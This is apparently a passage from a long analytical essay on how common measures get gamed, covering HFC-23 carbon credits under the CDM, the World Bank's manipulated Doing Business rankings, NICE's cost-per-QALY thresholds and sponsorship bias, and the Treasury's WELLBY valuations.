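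The match is this close partly by luck, since the middle scenario uses a growth rate that one expert suggested. The calculation may also understate the CDM's benefit. It counts each tonne of HFC-23 as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a later scientific estimate, both when factories destroy the gas and when they receive credits for it. But each tonne of gas earned only 11,700 credits. If buyers emitted 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each credited tonne of gas, and factories prevented 14,800 tonnes for each tonne they destroyed, the middle scenario becomes a net cut of about 129 million tonnes.

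The gaming may therefore have wasted a lot of money without doing much damage to the climate. By 2010 HFC-23 projects had received 52 per cent of all the credits the CDM had issued, though none of the factories was in Africa or in any of the least developed countries. Still, buyers got an enormous quantity of a potent gas destroyed for less than cutting their own emissions would have cost. A common unit is attractive for dividing a health budget for the same reason, because it helps people find cheap gains.

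### Why the Board might give in

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that tighter baselines don't solve the problem, because even a Board that knew the true baseline would issue the credits. In his model, a developer first decides whether to run a factory that would be worth running only if it earned credits. The factory then burns nearly all its waste gas if the Board issues credits, and vents all of it if the Board refuses. Issuing credits does less damage, so the Board issues them. The developer expects this and runs the factory, even if the Board has announced a tough policy in advance. If the situation keeps recurring, developers who always go ahead still get the credits.

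The model counts only the factory's emissions, but each credit also allows its buyer to emit another tonne. If buyers use all the credits, they emit as much as the factory destroys, so issuing the credits doesn't reduce total emissions. A Board that counted the buyers' emissions would have much less reason to give in. The real Board suspended the HFC-23 rule in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues*.

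### Tighter baselines

In 2011 the UN panel recommended capping the waste ratio that factories could claim at 1 per cent, or 1.2 per cent if they also destroyed gas from production lines that could not earn credits. CDM Watch wanted a cap of 0.2 per cent. The table shows what each cap would mean for a factory whose real ratio is 3 per cent, with credits at 10 dollars each.

| Waste ratio the factory can claim | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Revenue per tonne of refrigerant | Share of waste gas that earns credits |
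|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $3,510 | 100% |
| 1.2% | 140 | $1,404 | 40% |
| 1% | 117 | $1,170 | 33% |
| 0.2% | 23 | $234 | 7% |

Even the Changshu factory ran slightly above 1 per cent when it had no reason to generate extra gas, so a limit of 1 per cent should remove the incentive to keep waste high. But CDM Watch (2011) objected that credits could still be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, so factories might still produce refrigerant that nobody wanted. With a limit of 0.2 per cent, that would rarely be profitable. CDM Watch calculated that factories with incinerators could cover their running costs even if credits fell to 1 dollar, so they would still burn their gas. The 0.2 per cent limit would effectively give HFC-23 its own price, since the factory in the table would earn credits for only one tonne of waste gas in fifteen.

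A correction can easily create a new way to cheat, as the panel found with its more generous limit of 1.2 per cent. The panel considered a factory that made 30,000 tonnes of refrigerant on lines that could earn credits and 2,000 tonnes on a line that could not. The higher limit would earn the factory 702,000 extra credits a year, but only if it destroyed at least that much extra gas, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At a waste ratio of 2 per cent, the small line generated only 468,000 tonnes' worth. The factory could qualify by letting that line's ratio rise to 3 per cent. The panel had to add a minimum size for such lines to prevent this.

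### Excluding the credits or paying separately

The European Union, which had taken about 60 per cent of HFC-23 credits, stopped accepting them after April 2013. It was such a large buyer that its exit alone removed much of the reward for making extra gas, whereas no single user of LIBOR wanted to leave first. The exit also removed much of the payment for burning the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the scheme. Campaigners claimed in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* that China had threatened to vent all its HFC-23 unless the EU relented.

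A separate fund could pay for incinerators and their running costs, so that factories neither vented the gas nor profited from making more. Calel prefers this if the Board can't credibly refuse credits. A similar fund already helps developing countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Polluting the Protocol* (2024), a briefing by the campaign group EIA, cites that fund's own estimate that it has prevented emissions at an average cost of 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

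A payment for one gas is a local measure, and it works well here because the gas comes from a few factories with known costs. But governments would have to fund it, whereas companies paid for the credits. Somebody also has to identify the gas first, while a common price encourages people to search for cheap cuts that officials haven't thought of. As Calel points out, a solution for HFC-23 also does nothing about other projects with the same incentives.

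Governments face a harder version of this choice with the refrigerants in old appliances. EIA's *Evaluating Options for Sustainably Financed Action on ODS and HFC Banks* (2026) reports estimates that destroying them would cost between $675 million and $6.7 billion a year, and notes that some smaller developing countries are considering carbon credits to fund it. With costs so uncertain, a fund could easily pay far too much or too little.

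Countries can now trade emission cuts under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, and some buyers no longer treat every tonne of cuts as equal. Kenya's climate envoy complained in Semafor's *COP30 has a carbon trading problem* that buyers were "picky". European buyers were much more interested in expensive technological projects than in the forests that many African countries could offer most readily. If buyers will pay more for credits they trust, anyone who finds a cheap way to generate doubtful ones has less to gain. But sellers then have to satisfy each buyer's idea of a good project.

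## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The factories that sold carbon credits accepted the counting rule and changed how they operated. A government can also ask the people who maintain a measure for a better score. A universal measure makes this easier because there is only one group to ask.

For 17 years the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, published a report called Doing Business. It ranked countries by how easily a small or medium-sized company could operate there. The Bank abolished the report in September 2021, after investigators described how its staff had altered the figures for four countries.

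### How the ranking worked

The first edition covered 133 countries and five sets of indicators, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. Later editions covered 190 countries and twelve sets, ten of which counted towards the overall rank. The indicators measured areas such as registering a company, getting credit and paying taxes. People in each country's private sector told the Bank's staff what the rules required and how long each step took. The staff turned these answers into a score for each topic, averaged the ten scores and ranked the countries by the average.

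At first the Bank published its data without ranking countries. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, quote a 2005 Bank staff paper which explained that a single rank was attractive because politicians and journalists could easily understand it, and because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Simeon Djankov, a founder of the Doing Business report, was one of the staff paper's four authors.

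Governments wanted to rank highly. In 2006 King Abdullah announced that Saudi Arabia should be among the top ten countries by 2010. Doshi and his co-authors think governments cared mainly because investors and voters were watching, and because a poor rank made particular ministers look incompetent. They gave professional investors different information and found that the ranking affected how the investors judged opportunities in a country. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, also used parts of the index to decide which countries to fund.

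### China in the 2018 edition

The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale in January 2021 to find out how the irregularities had happened. Its lawyers collected about five million documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents their findings.

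In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it expected China to play a key part. China stood 78th in that year's ranking. Starting in May, senior Chinese officials complained to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, that the rank didn't reflect their reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating, but he also encouraged them to make reforms that would raise China's rank under the existing method.

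The draft of the next edition put China 85th. China had improved, but the countries near it in the ranking had improved more. On 14 October a senior Chinese official had dinner with Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, and told her she was "the responsible person" for making sure the report acknowledged China's reforms.

Two days later the Doing Business team cleared the report for printing with China still 85th. Kim's aides then told the team to calculate China's rank if its figures included Hong Kong, which was ranked separately, at fifth. China would have risen to 70th. Georgieva ruled this out for political reasons, so the team considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. But that change would also have raised some of China's peers, and the team dropped it.

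Djankov, by then an adviser to Georgieva, worked with the team's leaders to find individual figures that they could plausibly change. Experts disagreed, for example, about the effect of a Chinese law on loans backed by collateral. No other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit for it without changing any other country's score. This change and two similar ones, to the figures on starting a business and paying taxes, raised China's overall score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th place. The overall score was the average of ten topic scores, so the three topics must have gained nearly ten points between them. The seven countries that China overtook each fell by one place, which was unlikely to make any of them suspicious.

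Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it, although he thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The investigators found no evidence proving that he had directly ordered an illegitimate change. Georgieva, who was head of the International Monetary Fund when the findings came out, denied asking Djankov to get involved. In a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The Fund's board later reviewed the matter and kept her as head. Djankov claimed he had no part in revising the report and no memory of an email in which he approved the changes. The investigators believed the staff who contradicted him, partly because emails and building access records supported their accounts.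 They stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper.

### The 2020 edition

Two years later, Jordan headed the draft list of countries that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who now ran the department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, he thought the report would lose credibility if a country with Jordan's economic and social troubles came first. He sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, who found that the data were right. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

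Djankov told the investigators that the idea had come from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it. Machen and colleagues thought he had his own reasons. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking scored, and Djankov had given a speech there in January 2019 predicting that the advice would improve the country's results.

The case of Azerbaijan is harder to judge. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the Bank's data, which would have been an ordinary form of gaming. The team checked the reforms and confirmed most of them, but still left three out at his direction. He also learned that a planned change in how the Bank scored the protection of minority shareholders would lower Azerbaijan's score, and he brought the change forward by at least a year, which lowered many other countries' scores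 too. He maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate, but admitted that he might have been wrong to introduce the new method without first telling member governments.

| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Figures on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes | Rose seven places, from 85th to 78th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | An extra point on the treatment of debts, and less time to comply with a new sales tax | Overtook Jordan as the country that had improved most |
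| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | Less time to comply with a similar tax | No change in rank |
| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Left out three reforms | Lost nearly two points and dropped off the list of top improvers |

If Djankov was right about Azerbaijan, he was correcting a false score. But he overruled the staff who had checked it, and the Bank had no written procedure for deciding such cases. Whoever runs a ranking needs some discretion to deal with gaming, but an official can also use that discretion against a country he simply distrusts.

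### Pressure on a single keeper

China wasn't the only country to complain. Kim told the investigators that he gave every government the same reply. If lobbying for a better rank counts as an attack, this fits the claim that a universal measure attracts many attackers. Few of them seem to have succeeded. The Bank's managers reviewed data changes in the five editions from 2016 to 2020, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*. With about 190 countries in each, those editions contain roughly 950 country scores, and the known irregularities affected four of them. There may have been other irregularities that nobody could tell apart from honest judgement.

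I think China, unlike most of the other countries, had something the Bank badly wanted, which was support for a capital increase. An office that only produced statistics would not have needed that support. The Bank also earned money by advising governments, including on how to improve their Doing Business results, and most of the employees interviewed brought up this conflict of interest. A government could do the Bank a favour by backing the capital increase or buying advice, without mentioning its score.

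Influencing the ranking was also easy. Chinese officials already met the Bank's leaders regularly, so raising the subject again took about as much effort as a LIBOR trader's email. The expected penalty was small because the employees who knew about the changes were afraid to report them. Some were on short contracts and would have had to leave the United States if they lost their jobs. The irregularities came to light inside the Bank only in June 2020, more than two and a half years after China's figures changed, when Djankov had already left. Paul Romer, who was the Bank's chief economist and responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had warned how easily someone could manipulate the ranks. While still in that job, he had told a newspaper that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, then withdrew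 the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought the claim probably wasn't credible, but they didn't find the Doing Business numbers credible either.

Using one rule for everybody gave the ranking some protection. The team couldn't help China by counting only its better city, because the same rule would have helped China's competitors. When the team cut the time recorded for Saudi Arabia's tax, it had to do the same for the United Arab Emirates. Staff who wanted to favour one country could only change figures that depended on judgement and applied to no one else. If each country had its own measure, someone in charge of it who wanted to help that country could rewrite the whole formula without changing anyone else's score.

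Governments might also find it easier to pressure the people who produce a local measure. Frey and Gallus expected governments to manipulate their own happiness indexes, and a national statistical office is much closer to its government than the World Bank is to any of its 190 or so members. Several independent international rankings would be a better defence against manipulation, because a government would have to persuade the organisation behind each one separately.

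Such rankings already existed, but they were not independent of Doing Business. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group lists three that used Doing Business data as a component: the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, the Heritage Foundation's index and the Fraser Institute's. Changing China's figures at the World Bank could therefore have raised its score in all three without anyone approaching the organizations that publish them. Agreement among the four rankings was also weaker evidence than it looked, because they shared data.

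### Reforms aimed at the ranking

A country can also raise its rank without speaking to the Bank. Sandefur and Wadhwa note that the Bank boasted about countries designing reforms to improve their ranks. Such reforms are gaming only if companies are no better off afterwards. If a government cuts the time it takes to register a company from thirty days to five, the country's rank rises and people who start companies benefit too.

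The Bank's method of collecting data allowed countries to raise their scores through reforms that had limited effect in practice. China's score came from Beijing and Shanghai, so speeding up a procedure in only those two cities would have raised it as much as speeding it up nationwide. The old ranking also mostly scored rules as written, according to *Ease of doing business* (2026), a Mint opinion article about India. A law that officials ignored could earn as much credit as one they followed.

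In India, company registration has been easier to reform than the courts. Mint reports that a new company can now register, enrol for tax and be ready for banking within a week through one online filing. The courts have 50 million pending cases, about 80 per cent more than a decade ago. The online filing is a real improvement, but a company that needs a court to enforce a contract may still wait for years.

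It is hard to establish whether better ranks meant better conditions for firms. Countries with good ranks attracted more investment, but Doshi and colleagues point out that existing studies couldn't separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the published rank. Their own experiment with investors adds to the difficulty, because if investors respond to the rank itself, an undeserved rise may also bring in money. The extra investment therefore doesn't show that the rank was accurate.

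There is better evidence that the ranking led governments to act. Doshi and his co-authors found that reform sped up, on average, once the Bank publicised ranks, and that governments reorganised their bureaucracies in response. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used the same method to put pressure on officials across India. A ranking can also help a leader overcome resistance from officials who collect bribes under the old rules, or from monopolies that fear competition. The raw data alone would probably have had less effect, because few voters or journalists read tables of filing times.

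Rwanda was known for working hard on its Doing Business rank, but its reforms don't seem to have existed only on paper. In the Bank's newer assessment, described below, which draws on firms' reports of their own experience, Rwanda scores 71 out of 100 for how easily firms can comply with rules and use public services, compared with an average of 60. One country can't settle the question, and Rwanda may have improved for other reasons.

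The same publicity therefore produced both the reforms and the pressure on the Bank. It also gave the Bank influence over the political question of how much governments should regulate business, on which it had no explicit mandate. A country that climbed the ranking by removing a rule might have given up something the ranking didn't score.

### B-READY

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, or B-READY. The latest edition, *Business Ready 2025* (2025), gives each of 101 economies three main scores from 0 to 100, for its regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how easily firms manage in practice. It also scores ten topics but gives no official overall rank. Czechia leads on regulations with 80.73, South Korea on public services with 80.22, and Singapore on practical ease with 79.25.

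The scores draw on answers from about 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms, or roughly 50 experts and 570 firms in each economy. If each expert covered only one of the ten topics, there would be about five per topic, and a government could change a topic's score by influencing a few of them. Influencing hundreds of firms would be much harder, so the firm surveys are a useful check on the experts, although managers who fear their government may not answer frankly.

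WilmerHale had recommended written procedures, routine independent audits and open data. The Bank now publishes a handbook of its methods, a manual of procedures and safeguards, detailed data, and the tools to reproduce its findings. This material would probably have exposed an attempt to add Hong Kong to China's figures. It would have done less to expose the change staff did make, because anyone who repeated the calculation with the more generous reading of Chinese law would have got the published result. To catch that change, an outsider would need to see the experts' original answers and how staff had interpreted them.

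The same World Bank department that produced Doing Business also produces B-READY, and the Bank intends the results to support its lending and advisory work. Governments still have something to offer the Bank, but they can no longer ask for a better overall rank, and a rise in one of three scores may be worth less to them.

One drawback is that the official results don't show whether Singapore is a better place for business than South Korea. The World Bank also warns that changes in a country's score since the 2024 edition may reflect wider data coverage or a revised method instead of reform, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. For now, B-READY covers far fewer economies than the 190 in Doing Business, though the Bank plans to reach 164 by the end of 2026.

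As with the OECD's dashboards, governments can choose which result to advertise. *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services*, from azranking.az, praises the country's result on a single topic, in which its regulations scored 94.1.

Other people have put the overall rank back. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*, an article from Senegal, ranks African countries by a "global score" and puts Rwanda first with 67.94, the average of Rwanda's three main scores (72.54, 59.81 and 71.47). The Bank uses the same average in one of its own charts to sort economies into fifths. If investors and ministers start to follow the newspapers' version, they will again be relying on a single measure, and a government that wants to rise in the ranking will know to press the Bank for higher scores.

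## Life-years as a common unit of health and wellbeing

The Doing Business team compared whole countries. Health services have to make much finer comparisons, for example between a new cancer drug and a programme that helps people stop smoking, and they pay for both out of one budget. Health economists compare them using a common unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A lot of money depends on the QALY, so it is a good test of how useful a common unit is and how much gaming reduces that usefulness.

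### The QALY and the WELLBY

One quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life in full health. Economists give each state of health a score, with 1 for full health and 0 for death, and multiply it by the number of years a patient spends in that state. A drug that lifts a patient from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years yields one QALY, as does a drug that gives somebody else an extra year in full health. The scores usually come from surveys in which people compare imagined states of health.

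England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, or NICE, uses QALYs to decide which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It divides a medicine's extra cost over current treatment by the extra QALYs it yields. If a drug costs £60,000 more per patient and yields two more QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY. For more than two decades NICE compared this figure with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. In spring 2026, after a decision by the government, NICE raised the range to between £25,000 and £35,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how NICE applies the range. A medicine should cost less than the lower figure to get a recommendation. If it falls between the two, NICE also considers things like how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the drug is. Above the upper figure, NICE doesn't consider it cost-effective.

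NICE accepts a higher range for ultra-rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is hard to develop and test a medicine for very few patients. A drug that costs £90,000 per QALY would fail under the standard range but pass easily under this one, so its maker has a reason to define the disease as narrowly as possible, which would be a kind of measure shopping.

The British Treasury also uses QALYs to value a project's effects on health. It values broader effects on people's lives using the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a rise of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the main manual for judging public spending proposals, refers officials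 to the wellbeing guidance for the latest value. In the guidance's example, a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, so the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600, per person each year.

According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the Treasury set the bottom of its range of values for a WELLBY to be as consistent as possible with its value for a QALY. The top of the range comes from evidence on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. If the Treasury has overvalued the QALY, it has probably overvalued the WELLBY too.

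### What comparability buys

Suppose a health department has £10 million to spend on two programmes. Programme A yields one QALY for every £10,000 and programme B one for every £50,000. Without a common unit, the department might divide the money equally, which would give 500 QALYs from A and 100 from B. With one, it can see that A is better and give it all the money, which would yield 1,000 QALYs, or 400 more years of healthy life than the equal split.

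Now suppose that B's sponsor games the unit so well that B looks better than A and gets all the money. The department ends up with 200 QALYs. If this happens with probability q, the common unit still does better on average than the equal split as long as

1,000(1 − q) + 200q > 600,

which means q < 1/2. The department should therefore keep the common unit unless it expects such gaming to succeed at least half the time.

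This limit of one half holds however bad B is, because an equal split between two programmes always gives the average of the two. The common unit therefore beats an equal split whenever the department picks the better programme more than half the time. A common unit is most valuable when good programmes are rare and hard to recognise. If one programme in ten is as good as A and the other nine are like B, an equal split yields only 280 QALYs, and the common unit is better unless gaming succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. If nine are like A and one is like B, the equal split yields 920, and the common unit is worse if gaming succeeds more than 10 per cent of the time.

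The common unit could also attract a sponsor that the department would never have funded otherwise. If this sponsor's programme takes the whole budget and does no good, the common unit beats the split between A and B only when q is below 40 per cent.

The department could keep the common unit but cap any programme's share at 80 per cent. It would then get 840 QALYs if nobody gamed the unit and 360 if B's sponsor succeeded. If the cap didn't change q, it would raise the expected total only when q was above one half, and an equal split would then do better still. But the cap also reduces what B's sponsor can win, so the sponsor may not try. If the cap cut q from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the expected total would rise from 760 QALYs to 792.

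These calculations favour local measures by assuming that nobody can game the equal split. They also assume that gaming either fails or captures the whole budget. For B to overtake A, its sponsor would have to make B look more than five times as good as it is.

### Industry-sponsored studies

Many public and private insurers require a drug company seeking coverage for a new medicine to submit its own cost-effectiveness analysis, so the party with the most to gain calculates the score. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared sponsored analyses with others in a Tufts University registry. Of 8,192 analyses from 1976 to 2021, they counted 2,437 as sponsored because makers of drugs, devices or biotechnology had paid for at least part of the work.

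Most of the analyses (5,877) found that a treatment worked better than the alternative and cost more. Among these, the cost per QALY was 33 per cent lower in sponsored studies than in the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 40 per cent), after adjusting for disease, region, type of treatment and study design. Sponsored studies also had about twice the odds of finding a cost below $50,000 per QALY and more than three times the odds of finding one below $150,000. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in narrower areas, including cancer, antidepressants and statins.

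A distortion of a third wouldn't change the decision in the example, because Programme B would still appear to cost £33,500 per QALY, more than three times as much as A. A bias of this size can reverse a ranking only when the two programmes are fairly close in cost per QALY, and then the department loses at most about a third of the QALYs it could have had.

The bias matters more when an insurer compares each treatment with a fixed threshold. If a sponsor understates the cost by a third, a drug that really costs £52,000 per QALY appears to cost £35,000 and could pass NICE's current test. But 33 per cent is an average difference between two groups of studies, and some companies may have understated the cost much more than others.

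### Gaming or selection

Part of the difference might have an honest explanation. Companies presumably pay for analyses of products they expect to do well, and independent researchers may be more interested in doubtful ones. Xie and Zhou could adjust for the type of disease but not for how good each product was. A company can also cut its price until the drug meets the threshold, in which case the lower cost per QALY is real and patients and insurers benefit.

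Companies might instead leave unfavourable results unpublished. In the raw figures, 19.2 per cent of independent results showed that a treatment cost more than $150,000 per QALY or was both less effective and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 7.3 per cent of sponsored results. Suppose sponsored studies had originally produced the same mix of results as independent ones, and companies then withheld two-thirds of the results in this worst group. The group's share would fall to about 7.3 per cent, and the share of results below $50,000 per QALY would rise from 65.4 to 75 per cent. The actual share below $50,000 among sponsored results was 78.1 per cent. Even if nobody altered an analysis, withholding results could therefore explain about three-quarters of the gap in this share between independent and sponsored results.

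Withholding bad results is a form of gaming, since it makes a company's products look better without improving them. But a company that never paid for analyses of its weakest products would leave the same pattern in the registry. Independent researchers may hold back bad results too. About 70 per cent of all published results were below $50,000 per QALY. Xie and Zhou take this as a sign of publication bias, and they think sponsorship bias could be worse than their estimate.

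Comparing two types of study gives better evidence that some companies shape the results. In a trial-based study, economists use cost and health data from patients in a clinical trial. In a model-based study, they combine figures from several sources and project them many years ahead, so they make far more choices. Xie and Zhou found a significant difference between sponsored and independent results in model-based studies but not in trial-based ones. If companies only chose better products to study, the difference should appear in both.

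Only a minority of the studies were trial-based, however, so a real difference among them might have gone undetected. They may also have covered different kinds of treatment. Still, the result fits with earlier findings that sponsored studies tend to use inputs that favour the sponsor's product. Some of the 33 per cent is probably gaming, but nobody can tell from the registry how much. A better test would compare a company's analysis of a drug with an independent analysis of the same drug, at the same price and against the same alternative treatment. Xie and Zhou could not judge whether each study used a fair alternative, and a company can make its drug look good by comparing it with a poor one.

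Sponsored studies in the registry were more likely than independent ones to have a quality score above 5 out of 7, and the bias showed up in studies that scored above 3. A checklist of good methods apparently doesn't detect the bias. An analyst can follow every reporting rule and still choose the most optimistic of several defensible guesses about how long a drug keeps working.

### One review for a whole country

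An outside academic group examines the evidence and economic model that a company submits to NICE. The group can question the company's assumptions and rerun the model with different ones, and NICE's committee considers both versions. If the company assumes that a drug's benefit lasts for life when the trial ran for two years, the group can show how the cost per QALY changes if the benefit fades after five years.

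This defence is pooled, so one careful review protects everyone who relies on the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs £200,000 and that there are forty regional health authorities. NICE recommends around 70 treatments a year, so reviewing that many once would cost £14 million. If each authority reviewed all 70 to the same standard, together they would spend £560 million. If they split the £14 million instead, each would have £5,000 per treatment, which wouldn't pay for much checking of a complicated model.

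The forty authorities could still share one review without sharing one measure. The reviewers could estimate how much longer patients live and what side effects they suffer, and each authority could then decide how much those things matter. The authorities would lose some comparability, but a small one would no longer need its own experts to catch a misleading forecast. Many disputes about a company's model concern facts, so one group of experts can investigate them for authorities with quite different values.

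Many poorer countries have no such review. Xie and Zhou warn that these countries rely on published analyses because they have little capacity to do their own, and so may pay too much for drugs. Companies may also adapt one economic model for several countries, changing the prices and other local details. An optimistic assumption in the original could then carry over to every adapted version. In terms of the earlier model, the trick takes little work to transfer, and countries without reviewers are the easiest targets.

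McMaster University's *Industry funded studies more likely to find new treatments cost effective* reports that a linked editorial called for more independent studies and for open-source models that anyone can inspect. Open models would let a health ministry with few economists use criticisms that experts elsewhere had already made. They would also help companies learn which assumptions reviewers tend to accept.

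### Pressure on the threshold

A single reviewer gives companies and governments one body to pressure, as the World Bank's experience showed. The new NICE range came out of trade negotiations. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes to medicines access* (2026) presents it as part of an agreement under which British medicines enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. The health department proposed changing the regulations so that a minister could direct NICE on the threshold.

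NICE thinks an elected government should decide how much to spend in a tax-funded health service. But health economist Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision*, objects that ministers have taken this decision away from a body whose independence protected the NHS budget. She says the deal will cost the NHS about £3 billion, mostly through higher prices for branded medicines. She cites York University research suggesting that the same money could yield 618,000 QALYs if spent on prevention, about three times as many as if spent on treatment.

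Her figures imply that prevention costs roughly £4,900 per QALY and treatment £14,600. At £35,000 per QALY, the top of the new range, £3 billion would buy only about 86,000 QALYs. The actual loss depends on which medicines the NHS buys and what it gives up to pay for them. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports a much more favourable view from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the industry's trade body.

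The higher threshold changed what happens to a drug with a given cost per QALY, but it didn't change any drug's cost per QALY, so it wasn't gaming in the sense used so far. But for a company whose drug costs £34,000 per QALY, a higher threshold is as good as a better score, and it also helps every other company in the same position. Protecting the calculation from gaming therefore isn't enough if a powerful party can get the threshold changed.

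The industry didn't get everything it wanted. In 2026 NICE also changed how it scores patients' quality of life by adopting a newer version of its questionnaire. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, explains on the ABPI's website that the change could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve patients' lives without extending them. Although ministers had decided how much a QALY was worth, NICE was apparently still willing to change how it counted QALYs in a way that some companies disliked.

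### How someone could game a WELLBY

Nobody has published a study of WELLBYs like Xie and Zhou's, perhaps because few decisions have yet depended on WELLBYs. The Treasury's example suggests where problems might arise. If the 0.2-point improvement lasts two years, it is worth £5,200 per participant before discounting later benefits. If the project's sponsor claims that it will last five years, the estimate rises to £13,000. The sponsor can get the higher figure by making an optimistic forecast, as in a model-based study of a drug, without falsifying any survey answers.

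A sponsor may also be able to choose how to value the benefit. While preparing for a review of its prices in 2019, Anglian Water commissioned a study of how flooding affected its customers' life satisfaction. HM Treasury converts the results into money and compares them with the results of asking people what they would pay to reduce the risk.

| Type of flooding | Value per property in WELLBYs | Value from asking what people would pay | Difference |
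|---|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 | 28% |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 | 43% |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 | 127% |

A company that wanted approval for more flood protection would prefer the WELLBY figures. The guidance gives a good reason for the difference. The life-satisfaction study looked at people whose homes had flooded, while the other method relied on people's answers about a hypothetical risk. The guidance doesn't suggest that Anglian Water distorted anything, but the last row shows that a choice between two respectable methods can more than double a project's apparent benefit.

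The Treasury has some protection against this. It advises analysts to put most confidence in well-designed randomised trials and natural experiments, and almost none in very small trials of fairly trivial projects with poorly measured results. It also recommends comparing several methods, as in the table. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) says that the Treasury doesn't simply rank projects with different aims by their ratio of benefits to costs. Sponsors therefore have less to gain from inflating the ratio, because a higher ratio doesn't automatically win funding. But the Treasury also gives up some of the gain in the £10 million example, which came from following the ranking.

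WELLBY estimates can mislead even when nobody games them, through the causal form of Goodhart's law. *Wellbeing Public Policy Needs More Theory* (Fabian, Agarwala et al., 2021) points out that most of these estimates come from correlations, which may change once a government acts on them or circumstances change. It discusses evidence that a university degree goes with higher life satisfaction among the least satisfied people but lower satisfaction among the most satisfied. A government that funded more degrees on the basis of the average could be disappointed, depending on who took them.

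Fabian and colleagues also worry that people change how they use the scale. Someone who answers 7 both before an illness and several years after it may have recovered her old satisfaction, or may now mean something different by 7. If she is using the scale differently, a WELLBY in one year isn't quite the same as a WELLBY in another. Better audits wouldn't fix this, because she is answering honestly both times.

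### One question or several

The WELLBY depends on a single question about life satisfaction. Several researchers object to measuring wellbeing this way, mostly because they think one measure fits some people, places or purposes badly. Like correlated failure, this problem would remain even if nobody could gain from a false score.

Tyler VanderWeele and Byron Johnson's Composite Flourishing Index covers 22 countries and uses twelve questions about health, money, happiness, character, purpose and relationships. They argue that the single question used in the World Happiness Report gives too much influence to income, which raises the Nordic countries' rankings. Indonesia, Mexico and the Philippines rank highest on their own index. Their objection is about how well the single question measures wellbeing, and it would remain even if everyone answered honestly.

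Helliwell, Layard and colleagues reply in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best* that most parts of such an index are causes of wellbeing. Friends and good health help people to live well, but each person can best judge how well her life is going as a whole. Researchers who combine twelve answers also have to decide how much each one counts. According to Helliwell and colleagues, Indonesia ranks above Sweden because of the weights the researchers chose, not because Indonesians rate their lives more highly. They add that policymakers need a single outcome to compare their options, which is again the argument from comparability. All six edit the World Happiness Report, so they are defending their own method.

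Their point about weights also bears on gaming, although they don't make that argument. A single question has no weights for a government to adjust, but anything that distorts the answers affects the score in full. If a change in the survey raised answers by 0.3 points, as moving the political questions may have done in Gallup's polls, the single-question score would rise by 0.3. An average of twelve questions would rise by only 0.025 if the change affected one of them. But if the change put people in a better mood for the whole interview, all twelve answers might rise together, and the average would be no safer than the single question.

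Helliwell and colleagues also mention that life satisfaction predicts election results better than economic measures do, and that it predicts migration patterns well. This supports their case that the question measures something people care about. Migration figures might also help expose a false score, since a government can't easily fake the number of its citizens who move abroad.

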